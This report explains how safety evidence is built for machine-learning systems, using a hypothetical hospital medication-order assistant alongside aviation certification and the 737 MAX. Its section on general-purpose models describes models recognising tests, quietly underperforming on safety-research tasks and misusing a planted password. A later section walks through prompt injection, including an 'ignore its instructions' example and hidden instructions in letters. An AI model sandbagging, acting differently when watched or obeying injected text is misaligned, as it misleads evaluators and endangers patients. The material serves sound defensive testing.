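Learning theory offers formulas for such bounds, based on the complexity of the model and the amount of training data. For large neural networks, many of these formulas give a bound above 100%, which is useless because it is true of any model. In practice, most of the evidence has to come from tests on varied and difficult data. EASA has funded the MLEAP research project partly to find workable methods.

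Robustness means that the model continues to behave acceptably when its input is slightly disturbed, noisy or unusual, although its output may still need to change. If a doctor writes "500mg" instead of "500 mg", the drafted dose should stay the same, but "500 mcg" (micrograms) should make it a thousand times smaller. The developer has to specify which changes matter before anyone can test for them.

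For small networks, mathematical analysis can cover every input in a given range, while testing covers only a sample. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe such an analysis of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction and dangerously close (less than 2,750 metres away). It also found that, at a certain minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away from one coming towards it, which was unintended. Random tests could easily have missed such a specific case.

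This kind of proof becomes too slow for large networks. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, and the analysis also needs full access to the model's internals, which suppliers rarely give. They recommend a statistical tool called RoMA instead. It makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the model becomes in its best wrong answer, and uses the spread of those scores to estimate how often a change would cause a mistake. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, where exact answers were available, the estimates were within 1% of them and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

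RoMA is less useful for the medication-order assistant. If "within 1%" means one percentage point, the margin of error is ten times the hospital's limit. RoMA also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold, for example when language models face typing errors. Random changes also do not represent someone deliberately looking for the input that breaks the model.

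### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the model makes dangerous errors at a rate *p*, and the integrator tests it on *n* independent orders. The chance that a single order goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The integrator wants a model at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

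For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 orders, or about 3,000. A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the limit.

If the integrator is willing to allow one error, it must add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup> ≤ 0.05

The test then needs about 4,740 orders. The extra work protects good models from bad luck, as the chances of passing show:

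| True rate of dangerous errors | No errors in 2,995 orders | At most one error in 4,742 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

A model with half the error rate the hospital allows would fail the shorter test more than three times out of four. A supplier that wants to pass reliably therefore has to aim for an error rate several times lower than the limit.

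The 95% means that a model at or above the limit would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. It is not the probability that a model that passes is safe. If nearly all the models submitted for testing were bad, a large share of those that passed would be bad too.

A test result is valid only under conditions that are easy to break. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach of the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, which has audited AI systems already in use. Its auditors require a precise statistical definition of the setting where the system will be used, a test on independent samples from that setting, and minimum performance levels based on risk. Common faults they have found include poorly defined settings and test data that had leaked into training.

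**Unrepresentative cases.** A random sample of 3,000 orders contains only about 150 for children. If all 150 are safe, the integrator can be 95% confident only that the model endangers fewer than about 1 child in 50. To show with the same confidence that the model meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 for children, the integrator needs about 3,000 children's orders, all of them safe.

**Cases that are not independent.** Suppose the 3,000 orders came from 600 patients, with five nearly identical orders each. The model would probably get all five right or all five wrong, so the test would provide little more evidence than 600 independent orders and would support a limit of only about 1 in 200. Running the same 300 notes ten times each would also add no new patients, though it would show how much the model's answers vary.

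**Reused or extended tests.** A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test. If the supplier submits five such versions, each tested on fresh orders, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Extending a test after seeing its results also makes a pass more likely. If the integrator finds one error in the first 2,995 orders and then decides to continue to 4,742, the chance of accepting a model at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The integrator should fix the number of orders and the allowed errors before testing begins.

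A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. New training, compression or different instructions change the model's error rate, and the integrator does not know the new rate.

The same arithmetic applies to small trials. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes flight tests in Florida in March 2021 by the FAA and the company Daedalean of a neural network that finds runways from camera images. They flew 18 approaches, to runways both inside and outside the training data, and the system detected runways from up to 5 kilometres away. The project also judged an early W-shaped process to be compatible with the FAA's rules. Even 18 flawless approaches would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 15%. A trial this small can show that a technique is promising, but not that its failure rate is low enough for certification.

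Testing also becomes impossible at the strictest levels. Showing fewer than one failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation's level C has a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, which would take about 300,000 failure-free hours to show. A hundred simulators could run those hours in roughly four months, if the simulations were realistic enough to count as evidence.

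### The draft standard and EASA's proposal

Aviation's main attempt to write these ideas into a standard is a joint text from EUROCAE, which publishes European aviation standards, and SAE International, which publishes American ones. The text will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It would add a layer for machine learning between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware.

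According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that do not keep learning in use. Developers may not apply it above level C, and they must still carry out a functional hazard assessment to establish the level. It does not cover information security or human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

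ED-324 is also late. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish it in June 2026. An earlier SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027.

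The delay affects NPA 2025-07, the notice of proposed amendment that contains EASA's draft specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA hoped to draw on ED-324 and worried that it would not be ready in time. The proposal is still not a rule. Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet answered the public comments on it.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal limits how critical an AI system may be at first and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers would have to train each new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. Until the specifications are final, EASA handles applications case by case, using special conditions based on its concept papers.

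### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA has also worked case by case, and its best-documented case is a cruise-level adviser from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The adviser suggests the best altitude for the aircraft. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the case, and one of them, Cofer, works for Collins.

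Collins chose the function because a failure would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a bad suggestion might waste fuel or create extra work. The function is at level D, the lowest level with safety objectives. This let both sides find out what evidence a neural network needs without putting passengers at much risk.

Collins began the process with a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain (ODD). The paper explained where the training data came from, how Collins prepared it, and which tools and settings it used in training. It also gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, a method for showing that the network meets the airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions its existing guidance does not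 cover. The method applies to equipment under several technical standard orders.

The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing approval system, and the FAA did not reduce the rigour it required just because the network was one part of a larger program. But this is an easy case, because Level D requires little and the original algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any input, which gives testers as many labelled examples as they want. The medication-order assistant has no such algorithm.

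### Process or product

The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. In technical meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table gives an invented requirement for each characteristic, using the medication-order assistant as the example.

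| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data | Drafts match the recorded dose in 99% of past orders |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it | Drafts orders for patients aged one or over; gives no dose for a baby |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes new predictions | At most 1 dangerous draft in 1,000 new orders |
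| Level of confidence | How good the model's calculation is, as a statistical measure | 95% confidence in that error rate |
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves when the input changes | Reordering the sentences in a note leaves the dose unchanged |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | Examples for every viable combination of drug, age and weight |

The argument for the FAA's position is that passengers' safety depends on the product. A team can follow every step, keep perfect records and still train a bad model, because following a procedure does not guarantee what a network has learned. Product requirements also give developers more freedom to use new methods, provided the result is good enough.

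No one can run 3 billion hours of tests, so assessors need process evidence to assess the risk of the most serious failures. EASA adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Two models may get the same score, but if one learned to recognise runways from a shadow that appears in every training picture, it will fail at airports where the shadow is missing. Records of the data and training can lead an assessor to suspect this problem, but the score alone is not enough unless the test includes such an airport.

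The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle, because both want both kinds of evidence. The FAA asked Collins about its training data and procedure, and the draft standard requires developers to verify the finished model. How much each kind matters should depend on how rare the failure must be. For the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, a few thousand good tests are stronger evidence than any description of the training. For a failure that must happen less than once in a billion hours, tests can only catch a model that fails far more often than that.

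*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which GE prepared for the FAA, examines a system at level A, the strictest level, using Overarching Properties. Developers using this approach must argue that the product has three properties: its stated behaviour is the behaviour people want, the implementation matches the stated behaviour, and anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. They can choose what evidence to use. The third property is particularly hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can list what else it has learned.

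The integrator of the medication-order assistant sees almost none of the supplier's training records, so it has to rely on testing the product.

### Tests of general-purpose models

Neither the draft standard nor EASA's proposal gives a route to approval for a large language model. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, might count as supervised learning, since Schweighofer and colleagues class such self-supervised training as a variant of it. But suppliers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and the first edition of ED-324 excludes it. EASA's proposal also leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

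Suppliers of these models have developed their own tests, which fall into two groups. Capability tests measure what someone could get a model to do if they tried hard. Testers may check whether a model could help with a biological weapon by giving it expert-level questions, setting it long practical tasks, or comparing how well beginners do laboratory work with and without its help. Tests of harmful tendencies measure what a model does without being asked. A tester might give the model a routine task on a simulated company computer, leave a colleague's password in a file, and record how often the model uses it to get round a restriction.

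Tests of capability and tests of tendency need different statistics. One success proves that a capability exists, but a failure proves much less, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may not have found the right instructions, or the model may have held back. Careful testers therefore give the model good tools and many attempts, and sometimes train it further on the task. Tests of tendency measure how often a model does something, so the formula for test size applies, but only if the scenarios resemble real use. Nobody has a random sample of the situations in which millions of people will use a model next year. Even if a test correctly finds a harmful act in only 1 of every 1,000 sessions, a service with a million daily sessions would have 1,000 such acts a day.

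A supplier can still set a minimum standard for a model's tendencies and enforce it. Suppose a company decides before testing that it will not release a model that exceeds its authorised task in more than 1 of every 1,000 simulated office sessions. A new model does so in 4 of every 1,000. The company should hold the model back, even if it is the company's most capable model and the launch date is fixed. But the company chose the limit itself, so enforcing it would not show that 1 in 1,000 was strict enough.

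Passing such tests is harder to interpret than failing them, because small changes in wording can alter the result. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases after minor changes that didn't affect the meaning. A model may therefore pass a test that phrases each request in only one way, but fail if the punctuation is different. Testers can reduce this problem by trying many versions of each request and reporting the worst results as well as the average.

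### When a model can recognise a test

Testing more versions of a request does not help if the model can distinguish them all from real use. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected the standard laboratory test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the difference, which researchers found by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

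Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios share features such as tidy descriptions, invented company names and an obvious opportunity to misbehave. If a model remarks in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged, that weakens the assumption that its behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. Every calculation of test size depends on this assumption. The remark does not prove, however, that the model behaves worse when it believes the situation is real.

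The stated purpose of a task might also affect how well a model performs it. Suppose a tester gives a model the same 1,000 coding tasks twice. The first set of instructions describes the work as product development, and the model completes 600 tasks. The second describes it as safety research, and the model completes 450 without mentioning that it has done anything differently.

An assessor who saw only the second score would conclude that the tasks were difficult for the model, although it scored lower partly because of what it had been told about their purpose. If a model behaved this way, a capability test presented to the model as a safety evaluation could underestimate a dangerous ability.

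An integrator can check whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test by giving it the same work with and without signs of a test. For example, it could run 3,000 real doctors' notes through the model twice. In the first set, each patient would have a name like "Test Patient 14" and the instructions would mention an evaluation. In the second, each note would look exactly like a request from the ward. If the model made dangerous errors more often in the second set, the integrator would have to discard the first result. If the results matched, the integrator would have ruled out only the effects of the differences it had varied. The model might still respond to another clue, such as the absence of follow-up orders for the same patient.

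## Evidence about interfaces between components, tools and people

In the first example of the medication-order assistant, a child's age never reached the dose software. Running the model on 3,000 test orders would not have revealed this, because nobody had specified that a draft must include the age. The integrator therefore needs evidence about what passes between the components, and between the system and its outside tools and users.

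### Contracts between components

An interface contract sets out what each side of a link assumes and what it guarantees. For ordinary software, engineers specify the format, units and timing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that the contract for a learned component should also cover where each piece of information came from, how long it stays valid, how the component expresses uncertainty, and what it does when it cannot determine an answer. They have vehicles and drones in mind, and they stress that such a contract only documents expectations.

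A correct interface specification does not help if nobody tests the software against it. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read it as newton-seconds. The specification required metric units, but the project's tests had not caught the mismatch.

The table gives a possible contract, with invented figures, for the link between the model and the dose software. The drafting component is the model plus the code that prepares its input and extracts its answer.

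| Term | Drafting component | Dose software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sends orders only for general-ward patients aged one or over | Returns "not checked" for any other patient |
| Patient | Sends identifier, date of birth and weight in kilograms, which ordinary code copies from the patient record | Returns "not checked" if a field is missing; never assumes an adult |
| Drug | Sends one code from the hospital's drug list, and the route | Rejects unknown codes and free text |
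| Dose | Sends a positive number, with a unit from a fixed list in a separate field | Rejects a missing or unlisted unit; never guesses one |
| Frequency | Sends the number of doses per 24 hours and the shortest gap between them | Checks the single dose, the gap and the daily total |
| Timing | Sends the time of the draft and of the weight measurement | Rejects drafts older than 15 minutes and children's weights older than 30 days |
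| Confidence | Sends a score from 0 to 1; of drafts that score 0.98, about 98% have the right dose | Passes the score on for sorting the pharmacist's queue; never relaxes a limit because of it |
| Inability | Sends "cannot draft" and a reason | Passes the request to the pharmacist, who writes the order by hand |
| Reply | Waits 2 seconds, then treats silence as "not checked" | Returns "within range", "out of range" or "not checked", with the age, weight and range it used |
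| Version | Sends the contract's version number | Rejects any other version |

The patient's details come from the record, not from the model's answer. Otherwise a single mistake by the model could corrupt both the dose and the weight that the dose software uses to check it.

To test the contract, engineers break its terms one at a time. For example, they send an order with no weight, one with a weight of zero, one with a dose written as "0,5", and a draft that is 16 minutes old. They know the right response to each in advance, so a computer can run thousands of these cases overnight. They also send valid orders and check that the meaning doesn't change along the way, so that 500 micrograms in the draft is still 500 micrograms on the pharmacist's screen.

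Rejected messages are easy to notice, and a sudden rise in them usually means that one side of the interface has changed. The dangerous failures are those in which the receiving side accepts bad data without raising an error. The dose software did this when it applied the adult range to a child, and Ariane 5's main computer did it when it treated the diagnostic pattern as flight data.

The confidence score needs its own test because a number can arrive in the right format and still be misleading. A language model can write "98% sure" without having calculated that figure. If the model gives 1,000 test drafts a score of 0.98, about 20 should have the wrong dose. If 90 do, the score breaks the contract, and the integrator should recalibrate or remove it.

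### Free text has no complete specification

A draft can satisfy every term of this contract and still name the wrong drug. The contract limits the model's output, but its input, the doctor's note, is much harder to specify. The integrator can restrict the note's length and language but cannot list everything a doctor might write. "Usual dose, double it if no better by Thursday" depends on an earlier prescription, a clinical judgement and a date. Ordinary software would reject this note as invalid input, whereas a language model will nearly always produce some answer.

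The training examples that stand in for a learned component's specification have the same gap. A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps, but the National Academies point out that the detector also learns from data, so it can miss inputs that are unusual in ways its training examples never varied.

An interface contract for a language model is therefore always incomplete. This is the main weakness of the approach, and better drafting will not remove it. The integrator can reduce what the contract leaves unspecified by having doctors choose the drug from a menu and use free text only for the reason. However, if every field were a menu, the form would not need a language model.

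Free text can also carry instructions. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the doctor's note and any attached documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the rest.

### Links to outside tools

This matters more when the model can act. A model that uses tools such as search, email or a database to carry out a task is called an agent. Suppose the hospital extends the assistant so that it can look up records and file its own drafts. The integrator should then specify what each tool may do, and enforce the limits in ordinary software outside the model:

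- **Permissions.** The assistant can read the record of the patient in the current request and add a draft to the pharmacist's queue. It has no access to other patients' records, email or the dispensing system.
- **Irreversible actions.** Staff can delete a bad draft, but nobody can take back an injected drug. Only a pharmacist can release an order, and the approval covers that exact text. If the drug or dose changes afterwards, the approval lapses.
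- **Logging.** Separate software records every tool call, its result, the versions in use and the person who approved it. The assistant cannot edit the log.

Testers can check the limits on what a model can do through its tools by calling the tools directly with forbidden requests, without involving the model. They then need to find out how the model uses the permissions it does have when somebody tries to misuse the model.

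In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions rather than data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a hospital's model to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the model will read while working for someone else, for example as white text in a referral letter.

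*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of indirect injection, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as healthcare and finance in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. The attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page. To succeed, the attacker's text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

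Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, so the testing method is now more useful than the ranking.

Even a 0.5% success rate can pose a substantial risk because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. However, the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

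Results also depend heavily on the test. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 longer command-line tasks and planted 56 kinds of attack in files, file names and program output. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average was 19.6% when a language model judged each run and 15.4% with fixed checks for evidence such as altered files, so the choice of scorer alone changed the result by about four percentage points.

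Developers often respond to attacks by adding warnings to the model's instructions. In cases where attacks succeeded unusually often, Nguyen and colleagues found that such warnings cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models became worse at their ordinary work.

Limits outside the model can prevent more unsafe actions than a safety prompt alone. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, compares several defences against strong attacks. With only a safety prompt, 37.8% of cases ended in an unsafe tool action. Adding a second language model as a judge reduced this to 15%. Banning the riskiest tool reduced it to 5%, but also prevented legitimate use of that tool. A gate that required proof of authorisation before risky actions reduced it to zero, because none of the attacks carried the required authorisation. This result supports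 the use of gates, but the test didn't cover attackers who can forge or borrow an authorisation.

A gate also cannot stop harm that falls within the agent's permissions. The assistant has permission to draft orders, so a hidden instruction could make it draft a dangerous one. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injections succeeded in 102 of 108 trials using simulated conversations between patients and commercial language models. The models' recommendations included drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. Some of the injected texts cited invented guidelines and studies. If the assistant repeated such a citation on the approval screen, it might also mislead the pharmacist.

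The integrator should plant hostile instructions in copies of real letters, laboratory reports and notes, and run each case with and without the instruction. Testers should judge the outcome from the drafts and the log, because a compromised model may still reply normally. They should also let skilled people adapt their attacks after each failure. The formula for test size does not apply here, because it assumes that cases are chosen at random, whereas an attacker picks the worst one.

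### System prompts and filters

If adding a few sentences to a system prompt can cut successful attacks by three quarters, those sentences are a safety component. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's text. Filters are separate programs or models that block certain inputs or outputs. Both change how the product behaves without changing the model, and someone can edit a prompt in a minute.

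In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a 7 July update to code upstream of the chatbot had unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI said the update had caused Grok to refer to existing posts even when they contained extremist views. The faulty code was live for 16 hours.

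By xAI's own account, the cause lay outside the underlying model, although a model trained differently might have ignored the same instructions. Still, tests of the model alone, using the previous month's prompt, could not have caught the change.

*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from US lawmakers, describes an earlier incident, in May, in which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's prompts without review. The lawmakers asked which checks it had introduced. Reviewing prompt edits would not necessarily catch the July fault, because the old instructions arrived through a code change.

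The integrator should therefore control the complete instructions that reach the model, however the software assembles them. It could compute a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions and have the software stop drafting if the fingerprint of the live ones differs. Each prompt and filter also needs a version number, an owner, a second person's review, retesting before release, and a quick way to restore the previous version. Quick fixes need the same controls. A week after the Hitler posts, xAI reported that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) records that the company responded by adjusting the prompts again.

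Filters need two measurements: the share of bad inputs they miss and the share of good inputs they block. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of notes would delay 20 orders a day in a hospital that processes 2,000.

### How much authority people keep

The last interface is between the system and its users. EASA's scheme has six levels of user authority, and the medication-order assistant is at Level 1B. The right-hand column shows what the assistant might look like at each level.

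| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Version of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Shows kidney results next to the order |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Drafts an order for the pharmacist to approve |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Sends orders, and the pharmacist can check and stop each one |
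| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Shares the orders with the pharmacist and handles some itself |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Runs several wards, and a pharmacist steps in when an alarm sounds |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | No pharmacist takes part |

A system's level depends on the most it can do, even if the hospital uses less, and a developer in doubt should assume the higher level. However, the levels describe only formal authority. A pharmacist who approves 600 orders in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and could have full authority but not enough time to use it. EASA warns in its paper for regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

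From Level 1B upwards, EASA also expects explanations that help users judge whether a suggestion is appropriate. The right amount of detail depends on the task, the situation and the user's expertise. A developer may want to know which parts of the input most affected the model's output. A pharmacist needs the dose per kilogram, the patient's weight and when it was measured, the normal range, and the sentence in the doctor's note that led to the draft. A newly qualified pharmacist may need more detail than an experienced one.

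The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance on AI and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The integrator should therefore test whether pharmacists catch more errors with the explanation on the screen, as well as asking whether they like it.

### Experiments on over-reliance

People tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from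 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the advice was bad. The size of the effect may differ in a working product, because the advice was simulated and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025) reports a trial that is closer to the running example. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of pills with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. They made 100 checks with AI advice and 100 without, and each set included 24 wrong drugs. Half saw only the AI's verdict on features such as colour and shape, and the others also saw a chart of its confidence.

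| Situation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI correctly advises rejection | 81.2% correct | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI wrongly advises approval | 81.2% correct | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI wrongly advises rejection | 94.6% correct | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice clearly helped. The evidence that showing confidence protects people from a wrong approval is much weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases and each group made only 30 decisions on them, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions.

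For the hospital, the more worrying result is that pharmacists working without AI missed nearly 19% of the wrong drugs, almost twice the 10% assumed in its risk budget. Comparing pictures of pills is a different task from judging a dose, so this rate does not apply directly to the hospital. But if the hospital's pharmacists missed 1 in 5 dangerous drafts, the limit on the model's dangerous errors would have to drop from 1 in 1,000 orders to 1 in 2,000. The integrator therefore has to measure the miss rate on its own screen, with its own users.

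### Measuring the pharmacist's miss rate

The integrator can do this by planting known errors in the normal queue. Experts write dangerous orders for fictitious patients with realistic records, and pharmacists review them among genuine orders. The pharmacists know that some orders are planted but not which ones. Software later in the process blocks every planted order so that a missed one cannot reach a ward, and the integrator tests this block before planting any orders.

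As the risk budget requires, the errors should be ones the dose software does not catch, such as the wrong drug at a normal dose or a second dose of a painkiller the patient has just had. The mix of errors should also resemble the mistakes the model actually makes.

If pharmacists catch every planted error, 29 errors are enough to support a miss rate below 1 in 10 at 95% confidence. A team with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10 would have a 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or 4.7%, chance of catching all 29, by the same formula as for the model's test orders. A team as weak as the unaided pharmacists in the pill trial would have about a 1 in 400 chance. To allow one miss, the integrator needs 46 planted errors.

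The planted errors also have to be rare. In the pill trial, 24% of the drugs were wrong, and people who meet an error every few minutes stay alert for the next one. At 1 planted error per 200 orders, the test takes 5,800 orders, about three days' work for the hospital. The pharmacists would normally see dangerous drafts far less often than that, so their real miss rate may be higher than the rate measured in the test.

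The 29 planted errors are also too few to support a claim about any one person. Spread over ten pharmacists, they amount to about three each, which isn't enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything after a glance. Approval times can help. If someone regularly approves complex orders in four seconds, the integrator has reason to doubt that the orders are being checked, even if the team scores well. The planted errors should also cover every shift, because a team that catches all 29 on weekday mornings may miss the same errors at three in the morning.

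## Assessing the integrated system

Suppose the model, the dose software and the pharmacists in the hypothetical medication-order assistant have all met their limits in separate tests. It is tempting to conclude that the assistant is safe, but that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The engineers found every hazard and traced it to a part whose requirement controls it.
2. Each part meets its requirement.
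3. The finished product keeps every part within its conditions of use.
4. The safeguards fail independently.
5. Combining the parts creates no new hazard.

Tests of separate parts mostly show whether each part meets its requirement, so an assessor also has to examine the hazard analysis and the whole product. Zheng and colleagues explain that a vehicle or robot can behave badly even when its model scores well, because the system can lose or distort information at every step from the sensors through the model to the physical action.

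### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had passed certification before its two crashes. Its MCAS software lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing had listed unwanted activation of MCAS as a hazard and had asked pilots to assess it in a simulator.

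The simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the fault that might cause it. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, this left out much of what the accident crews faced. The faulty sensor reading that activated MCAS also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The accident crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once instead of the single problem presented in the simulator.

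On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. If the pilots corrected the nose with their trim switches and the high reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. It did this more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The NTSB compared these two flights with the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. It found that the three crews responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

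Boeing had identified the hazard but relied on pilots to respond quickly, a safeguard it had tested only under easier conditions. The sensor fault that created the danger also made a quick response less likely. So multiplying the chance of a sensor fault by the chance of a slow response in the simulator would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

The premise about conditions of use also failed for this aircraft. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), examined the certification for the FAA. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the MCAS design reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without enough checks that they suited the new one. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. After the extension, Boeing repeated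 the simulator assessment and kept the same hazard grade, but it did not consistently update its safety analyses as the design changed.

No certification document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Because the 737 MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, the rules focused on the changed parts and the areas they affected. JATR concluded that this approach worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, system integration or human factors.

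The crashes had other causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the disaster. The FAA (2021) put the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands first on its list of safety issues. Testing the code against its specification could not have revealed either problem, because both were in the design.

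### Safeguards that fail together

The hospital's risk budget allowed the model 1 dangerous draft in 1,000 orders and assumed that the dose software and the pharmacists would each miss 1 in 10 of them. Now suppose that pharmacists miss half of the dangerous drafts that have passed the dose check. The rate of dangerous doses becomes:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20,000

This is five times the limit of 1 in 100,000. In a hospital that processes 2,000 orders a day, a dangerous dose would reach a patient every 10 days on average instead of every 50.

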